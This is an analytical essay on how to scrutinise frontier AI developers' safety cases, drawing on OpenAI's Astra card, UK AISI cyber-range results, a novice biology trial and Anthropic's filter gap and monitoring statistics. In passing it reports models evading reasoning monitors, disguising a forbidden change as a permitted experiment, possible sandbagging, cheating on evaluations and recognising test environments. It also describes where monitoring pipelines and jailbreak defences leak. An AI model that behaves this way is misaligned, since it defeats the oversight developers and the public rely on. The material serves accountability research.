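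OpenAI also seems to have an unpublished risk estimate. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework says the company currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyber offense, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and from loss of control. The Astra card names three catastrophic cyber scenarios: a self-spreading exploit against widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a major break-in at international financial institutions. OpenAI says it assessed, for each scenario, whether Astra reduces the skill, time, money or effort that an attacker needs. Section 10 of the card, which covers severe risks and safeguards, contains neither the findings for each scenario nor any probability.

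The card is much more informative about known weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledges that its new misalignment monitor can miss bad behavior and that harmful actions can happen before it intervenes. The monitor doesn't cover one of OpenAI's programming interfaces, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time, and it can't automatically pause some conversations on another. OpenAI also writes that if Astra tried to covertly underperform on tests, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

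OpenAI gives an argument for tolerating Astra's ability to evade monitors. Astra evaded them largely when testers instructed it to. Other tests suggest that it is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. It also seems unable to conceal complicated reasoning, so the danger may be limited to harmful tasks simple enough to do without written reasoning. This is the most developed reasoning in the published case for Astra, and an outsider can engage with it.

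One of OpenAI's tests complicates the argument. Testers told Astra to attack a decoy system and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, but did not ask it to hide anything. Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning, and the monitor that read only that reasoning caught far fewer attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every one. If OpenAI discovers that a model can undermine its safeguards, the Preparedness Framework requires the case for those safeguards to hold up despite that ability. The monitor that also sees actions is probably OpenAI's best answer to that requirement here, although Astra got past a monitor of this kind in a different test by presenting a forbidden change as a permitted experiment.

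### Who decided, and on what advice

The Preparedness Framework requires the internal Safeguards Report to match each route to severe harm with the safeguards against it, detail how well they work, assess the residual risk and note any limitations. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the question before the Safety Advisory Group as whether the model is "safe enough to deploy".

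The group can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose alternatives. For Astra, section 10 says that the leadership found the safeguards sufficient, but not when the group made its recommendation, whether it attached conditions, or whether anyone disagreed. These details would help a reader judge how close the decision was. OpenAI has promised to document the group's decision and reasoning internally, and its employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation. An employee could therefore learn more about the decision than an outside auditor can from the public card.

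Several outside organizations tested Astra's abilities or tried to break its safeguards. Section 10 does not report that any of them said whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The closest consultation was a two-day workshop on biology that OpenAI held with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders to prepare for future models that might reach Critical capability. OpenAI describes no similar workshop on cybersecurity, where Astra had already reached Critical capability.

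### What OpenAI's frameworks commit it to

OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks when it announced the Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026. A reader needs both documents because OpenAI makes different promises in each.

In the Frontier Governance Framework, "holistic judgment" refers to how OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a capability threshold, not to the later decision about whether to accept the risk. To be accepted, residual risk must fall "within acceptable levels, taking into account appropriate safety margins". If the risk is above those levels, OpenAI won't deploy the model until extra measures "sufficiently minimize risk". This rule is close to circular because the framework doesn't define an acceptable level, and the test for whether the risk has been reduced enough is whether it is sufficiently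 low.

The risk tiers don't solve the problem. The highest cyber tier has almost the same definition as Critical in the Preparedness Framework, and it describes what a model can do, not how much risk may remain after safeguards. Two companies could agree that their models belong in that tier and still disagree about whether to release them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the 2025 framework, argues that the framework's sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance and that the framework therefore isn't much of a commitment. The same criticism applies to the acceptance rule in the newer document.

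OpenAI's two frameworks also differ on disclosure. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits to documenting why a model's risks are acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. OpenAI doesn't say there whether anyone outside the company will see the justification. In the Preparedness Framework, it promises to publish "our reasoning for the deployment decision" for major deployments, though it may summarize or redact this reasoning to protect safety or intellectual property.

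OpenAI might be able to break its promise to publish its reasoning without violating California's SB 53. The law requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, but OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework as the one that meets the law, and the promise is in its other framework. A regulator could point out that OpenAI describes its practices as set out in both frameworks together, but I expect a company's lawyers would resist that reading.

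Other companies' documents share some of this structure. OpenAI notes that its paired reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and that Meta's Frontier AI Framework influenced its criteria for which capabilities to track. But the gaps in OpenAI's justification are not evidence of gaps at Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI, so a reader has to check each company's current documents separately.

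The table sets OpenAI's two frameworks, and what it published about Astra's severe risks, against the seven parts of a complete justification.

| Part | What the frameworks provide | What OpenAI published about Astra | What a reader still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance criterion | Safeguards must sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm; each safeguard should have an efficacy threshold | Safeguards must robustly prevent critical cyber misuse and rapidly contain misaligned actions | A measurable level of acceptable risk, and the efficacy thresholds |
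| Risk estimate | OpenAI estimates severity and probability for most of its risk categories | Three catastrophic cyber scenarios | The estimates, and the findings for each scenario |
| Credit taken for safeguards | An internal report on how well safeguards work and how much risk remains | Many test results and several known weaknesses | How much OpenAI thinks the safeguards reduce the risk |
| Margin for error | "Appropriate" margins; OpenAI may treat a model as over a threshold when it can't rule this out | Refusals count as correct answers in some biology tests | A margin for safeguards that work less well than expected |
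| Comparison with other models, or appeal to benefits | The Safety Advisory Group considers baseline risk; benefits are not on its list | Comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol, and an account of defensive uses | Whether either affected the decision |
| Who decided, and on what advice | The group recommends, leadership decides and a board committee oversees | Confirmation that the group made a recommendation and leadership found the safeguards sufficient | Dates, conditions, disagreements and any outside opinion on the remaining risk |
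| Conditions under which the conclusion would lapse | General triggers, such as further training, riskier integrations or a serious incident | A commitment to keep testing and fixing weaknesses | Conditions specific to Astra |

OpenAI published enough about the margin in the biology tests for anyone to repeat the reasoning, which is what a reader should hope to find. Astra refused many questions on a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge and scored 63.33%, below the 80% threshold. OpenAI then counted the refusals as correct, since a model that refuses may still know the answer, and the score rose to 90%, above the threshold. The safeguards section makes no similar allowance for a safeguard that might fail more often in real use than in testing.

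### Decisions without a published reason

OpenAI justified Astra's public release, but it also had to accept the risk of using the model in-house. The card's section on internal deployment describes encryption, monitoring, alignment tests that a model had to pass first, and an initial period of restricted use. The section doesn't conclude that the remaining risk was acceptable or explain why. Internal use should have its own justification, because a misaligned model inside the company could be much closer to the model weights and to the systems that monitor it.

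On August 28, OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra, explaining that new safety and security requirements were in place. This partly explains the decision, but not why those requirements were enough for a model that could turn out more capable than Astra. A month later, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework for them.

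OpenAI also gives no clear public answer for Astra on two risk categories in the Frontier Governance Framework. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation, which it considers better handled by measures such as monitoring after release than by testing beforehand. It does have tiers for loss of control, and the middle one includes the ability to reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read the model's reasoning. The card has pages of evidence on this ability, but its section on severe risks rates Astra only on biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and it never places the model in a loss-of-control tier.

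These gaps may shrink. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, has separate parts on research, internal deployment and external deployment, so it is the obvious next document to check for reasons missing from the September publications.

### Reasons for withholding detail

The strongest reason for secrecy is that details could help attackers, and this certainly applies to working jailbreaks and the exact behavior that triggers a ban. OpenAI kept its biological threat scenarios from the public but showed them to selected third parties for feedback, which is a reasonable compromise. A developer that cites security should be able to say whether it has done something similar with the rest of its evidence.

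OpenAI also withheld the names of the browser and operating system that Astra broke into, along with the configurations and methods, because the flaws might not have been fixed yet. This is a good reason, but it stops applying once the makers have fixed the flaws and users have had time to update. An auditor can then ask for the details.

Protecting future tests is another legitimate concern, because models can learn published material during training. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test that uses known flaws, and OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, but took control of the program by recalling and using a different flaw from 2024. This is a good reason to keep questions private while a test is in use, but it doesn't justify withholding the scoring method or the threshold. The concern mostly stops applying once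 a developer retires a test, although someone else may own the data.

Keeping test material secret also makes it harder for outsiders to find flaws in a test. OpenAI retired a biology test partly because some versions of its model had used the name of a setting in the test environment to infer how many answers were correct. Staff discovered this by reading the transcripts, so outsiders who could see only the scores could not have noticed it.

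Trade secrets are the least convincing reason for withholding this information. The Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to redact or summarize its disclosures to protect intellectual property, which could reasonably cover training methods or the design of a classifier. But it's hard to see what a competitor would gain from learning whether OpenAI requires a safeguard to stop 95% or 99% of attacks, or that one member of the Safety Advisory Group wanted another month of testing.

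## Checking the evidence on capabilities and safeguards

OpenAI's conclusion that Astra's safeguards are sufficient depends on factual claims about what the model can do and how often the safeguards fail. System cards contain many scores, but even an accurate score can mislead, because its meaning depends on how the developer set up the test.

### What a capability claim needs behind it

When a developer claims that a model is below a dangerous threshold, a checker should find out when the developer set the threshold and the test result that would count as reaching it. Until May 26, 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors. Anthropic then revised it to cover models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that its models may significantly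 help relevant threat actors but don't meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The new wording may well be better, since Anthropic meant it to track the danger more closely. But the same finding might have put the models over the old threshold, and a reader who saw only the conclusion wouldn't know that.

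The checker also needs the test tasks, or at least a sample, to see what the score measures and whether the model could have learned the answers in training. OpenAI worried that Astra had done so when it got a perfect score on ExploitBench, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that became public between June and August 2026. Astra still took control of the program far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI reported that Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. This is good evidence that Astra wasn't just remembering answers. But 20 tasks are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If a model solved 10 of them, its true rate on similar tasks could be between about 27% and 73%.

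Scores also depend heavily on the resources testers give the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models on two simulated networks with different limits on how many tokens (chunks of text) a model could use. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of leveling off, and took no technical skill. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the consulting firm Booz Allen had the models try to break into a live network, only Claude Mythos finished. A cheap harness, which is software that gives a model tools and keeps it on task, then closed the gap. A low score under a small token limit is weak evidence of what an attacker could do with a larger one, so a developer should report the token limit, the number of attempts, the tools and whether the model refused any of the tasks.

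Human baselines help a reader interpret a model's score. AISI estimated that people would need about 20 hours to complete "The Last Ones", an earlier 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. Without the human estimate, a reader couldn't tell whether the task was trivial or beyond human ability. How useful a baseline is depends on whether it was measured or guessed, and on how skilled the people were.

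Raw transcripts, the full records of what a model wrote and did during a test, let a checker see how it got its score. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating can make a score too high, while a broken tool or a refusal can make it too low, and a checker can't detect either problem from the score alone. AISI has released free tools for searching long transcripts, which makes their volume less of an obstacle, but getting them is harder. The EU code entitles the AI Office to at least a few random samples from each evaluation, but other people mostly have to ask. A journalist who asks would probably do no better than the US congressman Casar (2026), who requested logs of cybersecurity incidents involving Anthropic's models from the company and complained on September 2 that its reply didn't include them.

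Finally, the checker needs proof that the tested model is the one released. Developers save many versions of a model during training and may keep changing it after testing. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as many as the previous version. With only ten attempts each, this difference could easily be luck, but it could also be a real improvement that the first test missed. An outside tester can record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights and ask the developer to show that the released model has the same fingerprint.

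Test results depend on a model's safeguard settings as much as on its weights. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that some outside organizations test pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards, while the company's generally released models ship with classifiers. Reducing safeguards is appropriate when measuring what a model can do, because refusals would hide some of its abilities. But the results don't show what an ordinary customer can get the model to do.

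### Why a failed test is weak evidence of absence

A model that breaks into a network clearly has the ability to do so, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have needed more time, better tools, another attempt or a different prompt. If a model fails all 12 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 22% at the usual 95% confidence level. A much lower rate would be enough for an attacker who can keep running the model.

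Failures are even harder to interpret when a model recognizes that it is being tested. AISI ran OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sealed test environment and tried to hide where it was, but the agent still identified the institute by name and inferred who one of the human operators was. A model that knows it is in a test could behave better than it would elsewhere, or deliberately do worse on dangerous tasks (sandbagging). OpenAI has acknowledged that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert underperformance by Astra.

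These doubts weaken low scores on dangerous abilities and high scores on good behavior, which are the results a developer needs to argue that a model is safe. They weaken a high score on a dangerous ability much less, although cheating or memorized answers can inflate one. OpenAI responded sensibly to this asymmetry in August when it decided to act because it could not "rule out" Critical capability in Astra.

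### The UK institute's test of Astra's hacking ability

On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from its hardest cyber range to date, a simulated computer network in which people or models can practice attacks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers the Astra model released in September and its successor, which OpenAI released in mid-November and also rated Critical for cybersecurity.

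The range, called Zero Energy, imitates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection on individual machines. AISI built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. AISI's earlier ranges contained a deliberate weak path for models to find, but this one didn't. Each model started with network access but no credentials for the company's systems. Its one objective was to gain administrative control of the research section, and it had no instructions on how to do it.

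GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of the runs it completed. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). With 12 successes in 12 runs, the true success rate on this range is at least 78%, at 95% confidence.

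AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The results closely fit the part of OpenAI's definition about novel attacks on hardened targets, because AISI saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools. Sol's failures are also useful evidence, because OpenAI had rated Sol one level lower. If Sol had succeeded too, the range might have been too easy to show a difference between the two levels. The test provides much less evidence on the other part of the definition, which covers exploits for unknown flaws in real-world systems.

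We can't infer from the results how likely Astra would be to break into a real hospital or bank. Zero Energy had no security team watching for intruders, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' main password protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small, had no real users, and ran entirely on its own machines, whereas most organizations rely on cloud services. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. On the other hand, a bigger budget, a better harness or a skilled human steering the model could each have improved Astra's performance. An earlier AISI simulation that GPT-5.5 solved also lacked active defenses, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

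The results also don't show whether OpenAI was right to release either model. AISI ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards off, so it confirmed the danger without safeguards but learned nothing about how well the safeguards work. This makes OpenAI's claims about its safeguards more important, because if the safeguards fail, an attacker could get this level of help for a few hundred dollars. AISI also tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which it had from November 10 to 13, so anyone relying on the result should ask whether OpenAI changed the model before launch.

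A different outside test of GPT-6 Astra, from September, shows the risk of generalizing from failures. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covered attempts to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "Elite" ones. The December results for the same model suggest that it can nonetheless beat some well-defended targets. Both sets of results can be correct, because finding a new flaw in one very secure product is a different task from working through a whole network. Astra also did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that the difficulty labels are only a rough guide to what a model finds difficult.

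### The trial with 153 novices

Biological risk is harder to test this way, because a model can't grow a virus by itself and the danger depends on what people can do with its advice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They had access to a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI.

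The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed them. The difference was not statistically significant.

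The trial doesn't show that AI is no help to novices making viruses, though a developer might cite it as proof of that. So few people in either group succeeded that the results are compatible with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely. The researchers had planned on 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group completing the core tasks. Given the much lower rate they saw, they calculated that a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

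Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. But it's probably the best estimate from this trial, and it makes a very large effect on individual tasks unlikely.

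The trial does provide good evidence that test scores can exaggerate how much a model helps a beginner. The models had outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, but they often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and reagents, which the beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A developer that judges real-world danger by written tests may therefore overestimate the risk from beginners.

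The trial can't confirm that a model released in late 2026 is safe, because participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added partway through, and models have improved a lot since then. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. They made some tasks easier than real laboratory work and did not ask participants to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. They also did not study people with training, who may get much more out of a model. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial provides no evidence on safeguards either. Even a well-run trial is hard to complete and publish before newer models are released. This one ended in August 2025, and its results came out the following February.

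Its methods are still a good example for developers. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the people judging the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The researchers lowered the threshold for successfully producing the virus after the study had ended, but they did so before anyone analyzing the data knew who had used AI, and they disclosed the change. This makes the revised threshold much more trustworthy than one a company revises after seeing its model's scores. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, which could have biased it, although the funders had no authority over the design.

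### Reporting standards

Most readers can't run their own tests, so they depend on developers to describe theirs fully. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin and colleagues, is a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. It has 28 criteria in six categories: the threat a test is relevant to, how the developer built and graded it, how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's capabilities, the model's results, the human or other baseline, and the interpretation. Some criteria cover information that few companies volunteer, such as which results would prove the conclusion wrong, how much time staff had to interpret the results before deployment, and whether they disagreed about them. A developer can withhold sensitive details and still get credit if a third party attests to them.

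In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three model reports from spring 2025 with the standard. They chose the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these companies were already among the most transparent. Of the 23 criteria in their tally, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were at least partly met by at least one, and seven were met by none. Those seven included giving example questions, fully describing how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and naming concrete results that would overturn the conclusion.

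The average test met fewer criteria than this suggests, because each company met different ones. For its best-reported test, Anthropic at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria, and Google met 5 of 19. OpenAI met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another in the same report.

Some of the missing details would have changed how readers interpreted the results. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a multiple-choice format with one correct answer per question. When the test's creators used their harder format, which requires finding every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three.

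McCaslin led the work on the standard and helped grade the reports, so the graders weren't entirely independent of it. As precautions, two people graded most of the tests separately, all three discussed the disagreements, and they invited each company to object. A bigger limitation is that the standard measures how well a developer describes a test, so a poor test could still score well if the developer described it fully. The version they used also leaves out cybersecurity, trials with human participants and attempts to break safeguards.

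Readers can apply the same checklist to newer documents. OpenAI's card for Astra does fairly well at stating which scores would rule out a dangerous capability, but its four biology thresholds are undated, so it does worse at showing that OpenAI set them in advance.

### What a run of clean trials proves

Safeguard claims need different evidence, because the main concern is how often the safeguards fail. SecurityWeek noted that Astra refused 91.5% of attempts in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate therefore fell by nearly four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%, but about one attempt in 12 still worked against Astra.

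A perfect score can be misleading. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get past a safeguard and none succeeds. If each attempt has probability p of succeeding, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that we can't rule out at 95% confidence makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large, so after 300 unsuccessful attempts, the safeguard could still fail about 1% of the time.

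One failure in 100 may sound acceptable until we consider how many attempts people will make. The table shows what clean trials leave open.

| Clean trials in testing | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts at that rate | Expected failures in 10,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | over 99.9% | about 1,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | 63% | about 100 |
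| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 10% | about 10 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | about 1% | about 1 |

These are upper limits, and the real failure rate could be much lower, but a developer that wants to rely on a lower rate needs more evidence. It would need about 58,000 trials without a failure to show that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has less than a 5% chance of succeeding even once. A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

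Even these calculations understate the possible failure rate if the testers' attempts weren't independent. If they wrote 300 prompts by rewording ten basic ideas 30 times each, the result might provide little more evidence than ten independent trials, which would not rule out a failure rate as high as 26%.

Real attackers violate the independence assumption more seriously, because they learn from each attempt and share what works. A filter that always stops 99 out of 100 attack methods and never stops the last one has an average failure rate of 1%, the same as a filter that fails at random 1% of the time. But anyone who finds the working method will succeed every time until the developer fixes the filter. Independence can also fail in the developer's favor, since a teenager who has failed ten times with the same crude idea will probably fail the next hundred times too. The average rate therefore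 tends to overstate the danger from casual users and understate the danger from skilled, persistent ones, who are the most likely to cause a catastrophe.

A checker should ask for miss rates under adaptive attack, in which skilled people or automated systems see how the safeguard responds and keep changing their approach. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A developer that tests only against a fixed list of old attacks learns little about such techniques. It should report how skilled the attackers were, how long they worked, what they knew about the safeguard and how much effort the first success took. If it then fixed the weakness, it should let the attackers try again, because the earlier results apply to the safeguard as it was before the fix.

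### The gap in Anthropic's filters

A safeguard's miss rate applies only to the traffic it runs on. Suppose a filter stops 99% of harmful requests in tests but doesn't run on 2% of traffic. If harmful requests are spread evenly, about 3% get through, three times the rate in the tests. Attackers who know where the filter isn't running could get close to 100% of their requests through.

Anthropic disclosed a gap of this kind in its August 2026 Risk Report, which The Next Web excerpted. The company uses classifiers to block conversations that could help someone build a biological weapon. It first released models with these safeguards in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the classifiers didn't run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

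The cause was a setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off the blocking and also the logging that would have flagged suspicious conversations for review. Anthropic left the vetting of contractors to outside vendors, and wrote that many of them couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated kind of threat actor. It also thought that before April 2026 such a person could probably have gotten a job, for example in red-teaming, where people deliberately try to get harmful answers from a model.

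After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 review every message people sent during the period. Claude flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have had harmful as well as legitimate uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk.

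That conclusion is plausible, and searching every message was a serious effort. But by subtraction, about 378 of the flagged transcripts came from red-teaming, where a malicious contractor would have been hardest to spot because the job was to ask for dangerous information. If the 30 transcripts that staff read all came from this group and showed no problems, the 3/n rule would still allow for problems in up to about a tenth of the group. An outside checker should ask to have the rest read and ask how often Claude misses harmful conversations when it searches transcripts like these.

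The gap also undermined the first Risk Report, which Anthropic published in February while the filters were still off. The report did not consider the feedback platforms. It rated the risk very low, but Anthropic now thinks the correct rating was low. Jailbreak testing would not have revealed the error, because the classifiers could have passed every test and still been off on those platforms. To find a gap like this, a checker needs a complete list of the ways that people, including contractors, employees, business customers and testers, can reach a model, with evidence that each safeguard runs on each route. An easy way to check would be to send, through every route, a harmless test message that should trigger the filter. Anthropic wrote that the discovery makes other, similar problems more likely, and the same is probably true of companies that haven't looked.

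### Detection, response and performance after release

When a safeguard fails, the harm depends partly on how long the developer takes to notice and how long it then takes to act. A second incident on Anthropic's feedback platforms shows why these two times need to be reported separately. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get access to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which ran without the blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but the access had been possible for several weeks, including about two weeks for Mythos Preview. Reporting only the response time would have left out those weeks of exposure.

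Monitoring systems can also lose genuine problems between the first alarm and a human decision. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes details of how Anthropic monitors its employees' use of its models. One monitor checks a 25% sample of the steps in which a coding agent might do something with significant effects. A second stage removes false alarms, and researchers review around 50 cases a week. Mowshowitz noted that the second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it discarded most of the genuine problems.

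The losses at each stage of monitoring multiply. If a developer samples 25% of actions, its monitor flags 90% of the bad ones it sees, and the second stage keeps 40% of those, a single bad action has only a 9% chance of reaching a person. Repeated bad behavior is easier to catch. If the chances were independent, ten such actions would have about a 61% chance of producing at least one alert. A developer that reports only the 90% figure leaves out the fact that the system as a whole usually misses one-off events.

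Evidence from after release is valuable because it comes from real attackers, but it is incomplete. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) described misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026, and tried to judge how much AI had increased the speed, scale and depth of the harm. Cases like these show that some people get past the safeguards or find harmful uses that the safeguards allow. The company can't tell from them what share of misuse it missed, because it can count only the misuse it discovered. If a developer reports 20 cases this year and 40 next year, misuse may have doubled or detection may have improved.

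To tell these apart, a developer can have testers secretly attempt misuse on the live product and record what share of the attempts its monitoring catches, and how quickly. It can also ask victims, security companies and law enforcement how often they find misuse that the developer missed. A checker should ask for these figures for each major product, with dates, because a filter update or a new feature can change them quickly.

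## Checking the judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable

Even if a developer publishes all its evidence on a model and its safeguards, and nobody disputes any of it, a critic can still argue that the developer was wrong to accept the remaining risk, or that almost any model would have passed under its method. To check these objections, a reviewer needs the developer's rule for deciding what risk is acceptable, the date of the rule, and the steps from the evidence to the decision. The reviewer doesn't need access to the model.

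### The rule and how the company applied it

A checker first needs to establish when the company adopted the rule it applied, because companies can revise their rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them from February to July 2026. Frequent revision isn't suspicious in itself in a fast-moving field, but the company has to say which version it applied. If the rule changed shortly before the decision, a checker can apply the old rule to the new evidence. The timing hardly matters if the model passes both versions, but if it passes only the new one, the company has to defend the change as well as the release.

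The next check is whether two people applying the same rule to the same evidence would reach the same verdict. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn mostly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. A company that states no risk tolerance still implies one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't easily examine it. The scores cover only written commitments, so some companies may do better in practice.

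A company can also keep its rule but change what counts as meeting it. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models automating research with catastrophic results was very low, because Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. By then the model had maxed out most of the tests of this ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The tests may well have been too easy, but a reader who expected them to decide the matter would have expected a different verdict. A company that replaces a test with a survey should say beforehand how many respondents would have to answer yes to change its conclusion.

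### Margins and totals

The European Commission's code requires a safety margin, but companies often apply their thresholds without one, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out. A checker should compare the margin with the company's record of mistakes. For example, if Anthropic's margin allowed only for underestimated capabilities, it would not account for an error the company knows it has made, the gap in its biological-weapon filters that The Next Web reported.

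Companies also tend to judge each threat on its own. If five threats each carry 60% of the risk a company considers tolerable, together they carry three times the tolerable amount. Ziosi and colleagues found that frameworks often don't explain how to combine risks, or leave the method implicit. Simple addition can overstate the total, because an attacker who could use either of a company's two models would be counted twice. Nobody has a good way to weigh deaths against harms such as mass manipulation, either.

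A developer should at least say whether one unacceptable risk is enough to stop a release. Some risk managers use a principle called "globally at least equivalent", which allows one risk to grow if another shrinks by as much or more. Under this principle, a developer could accept more cyber risk because it had reduced biological risk, even though different people might bear the two risks.

### Comparisons with competitors, and claimed benefits

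*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reviewed companies' frameworks in October 2025 and found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Some of those companies have since revised their frameworks. A company that relaxes its safeguards because of a competitor's model has to show that the competitor's model is as dangerous as its own, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully raise the total risk.

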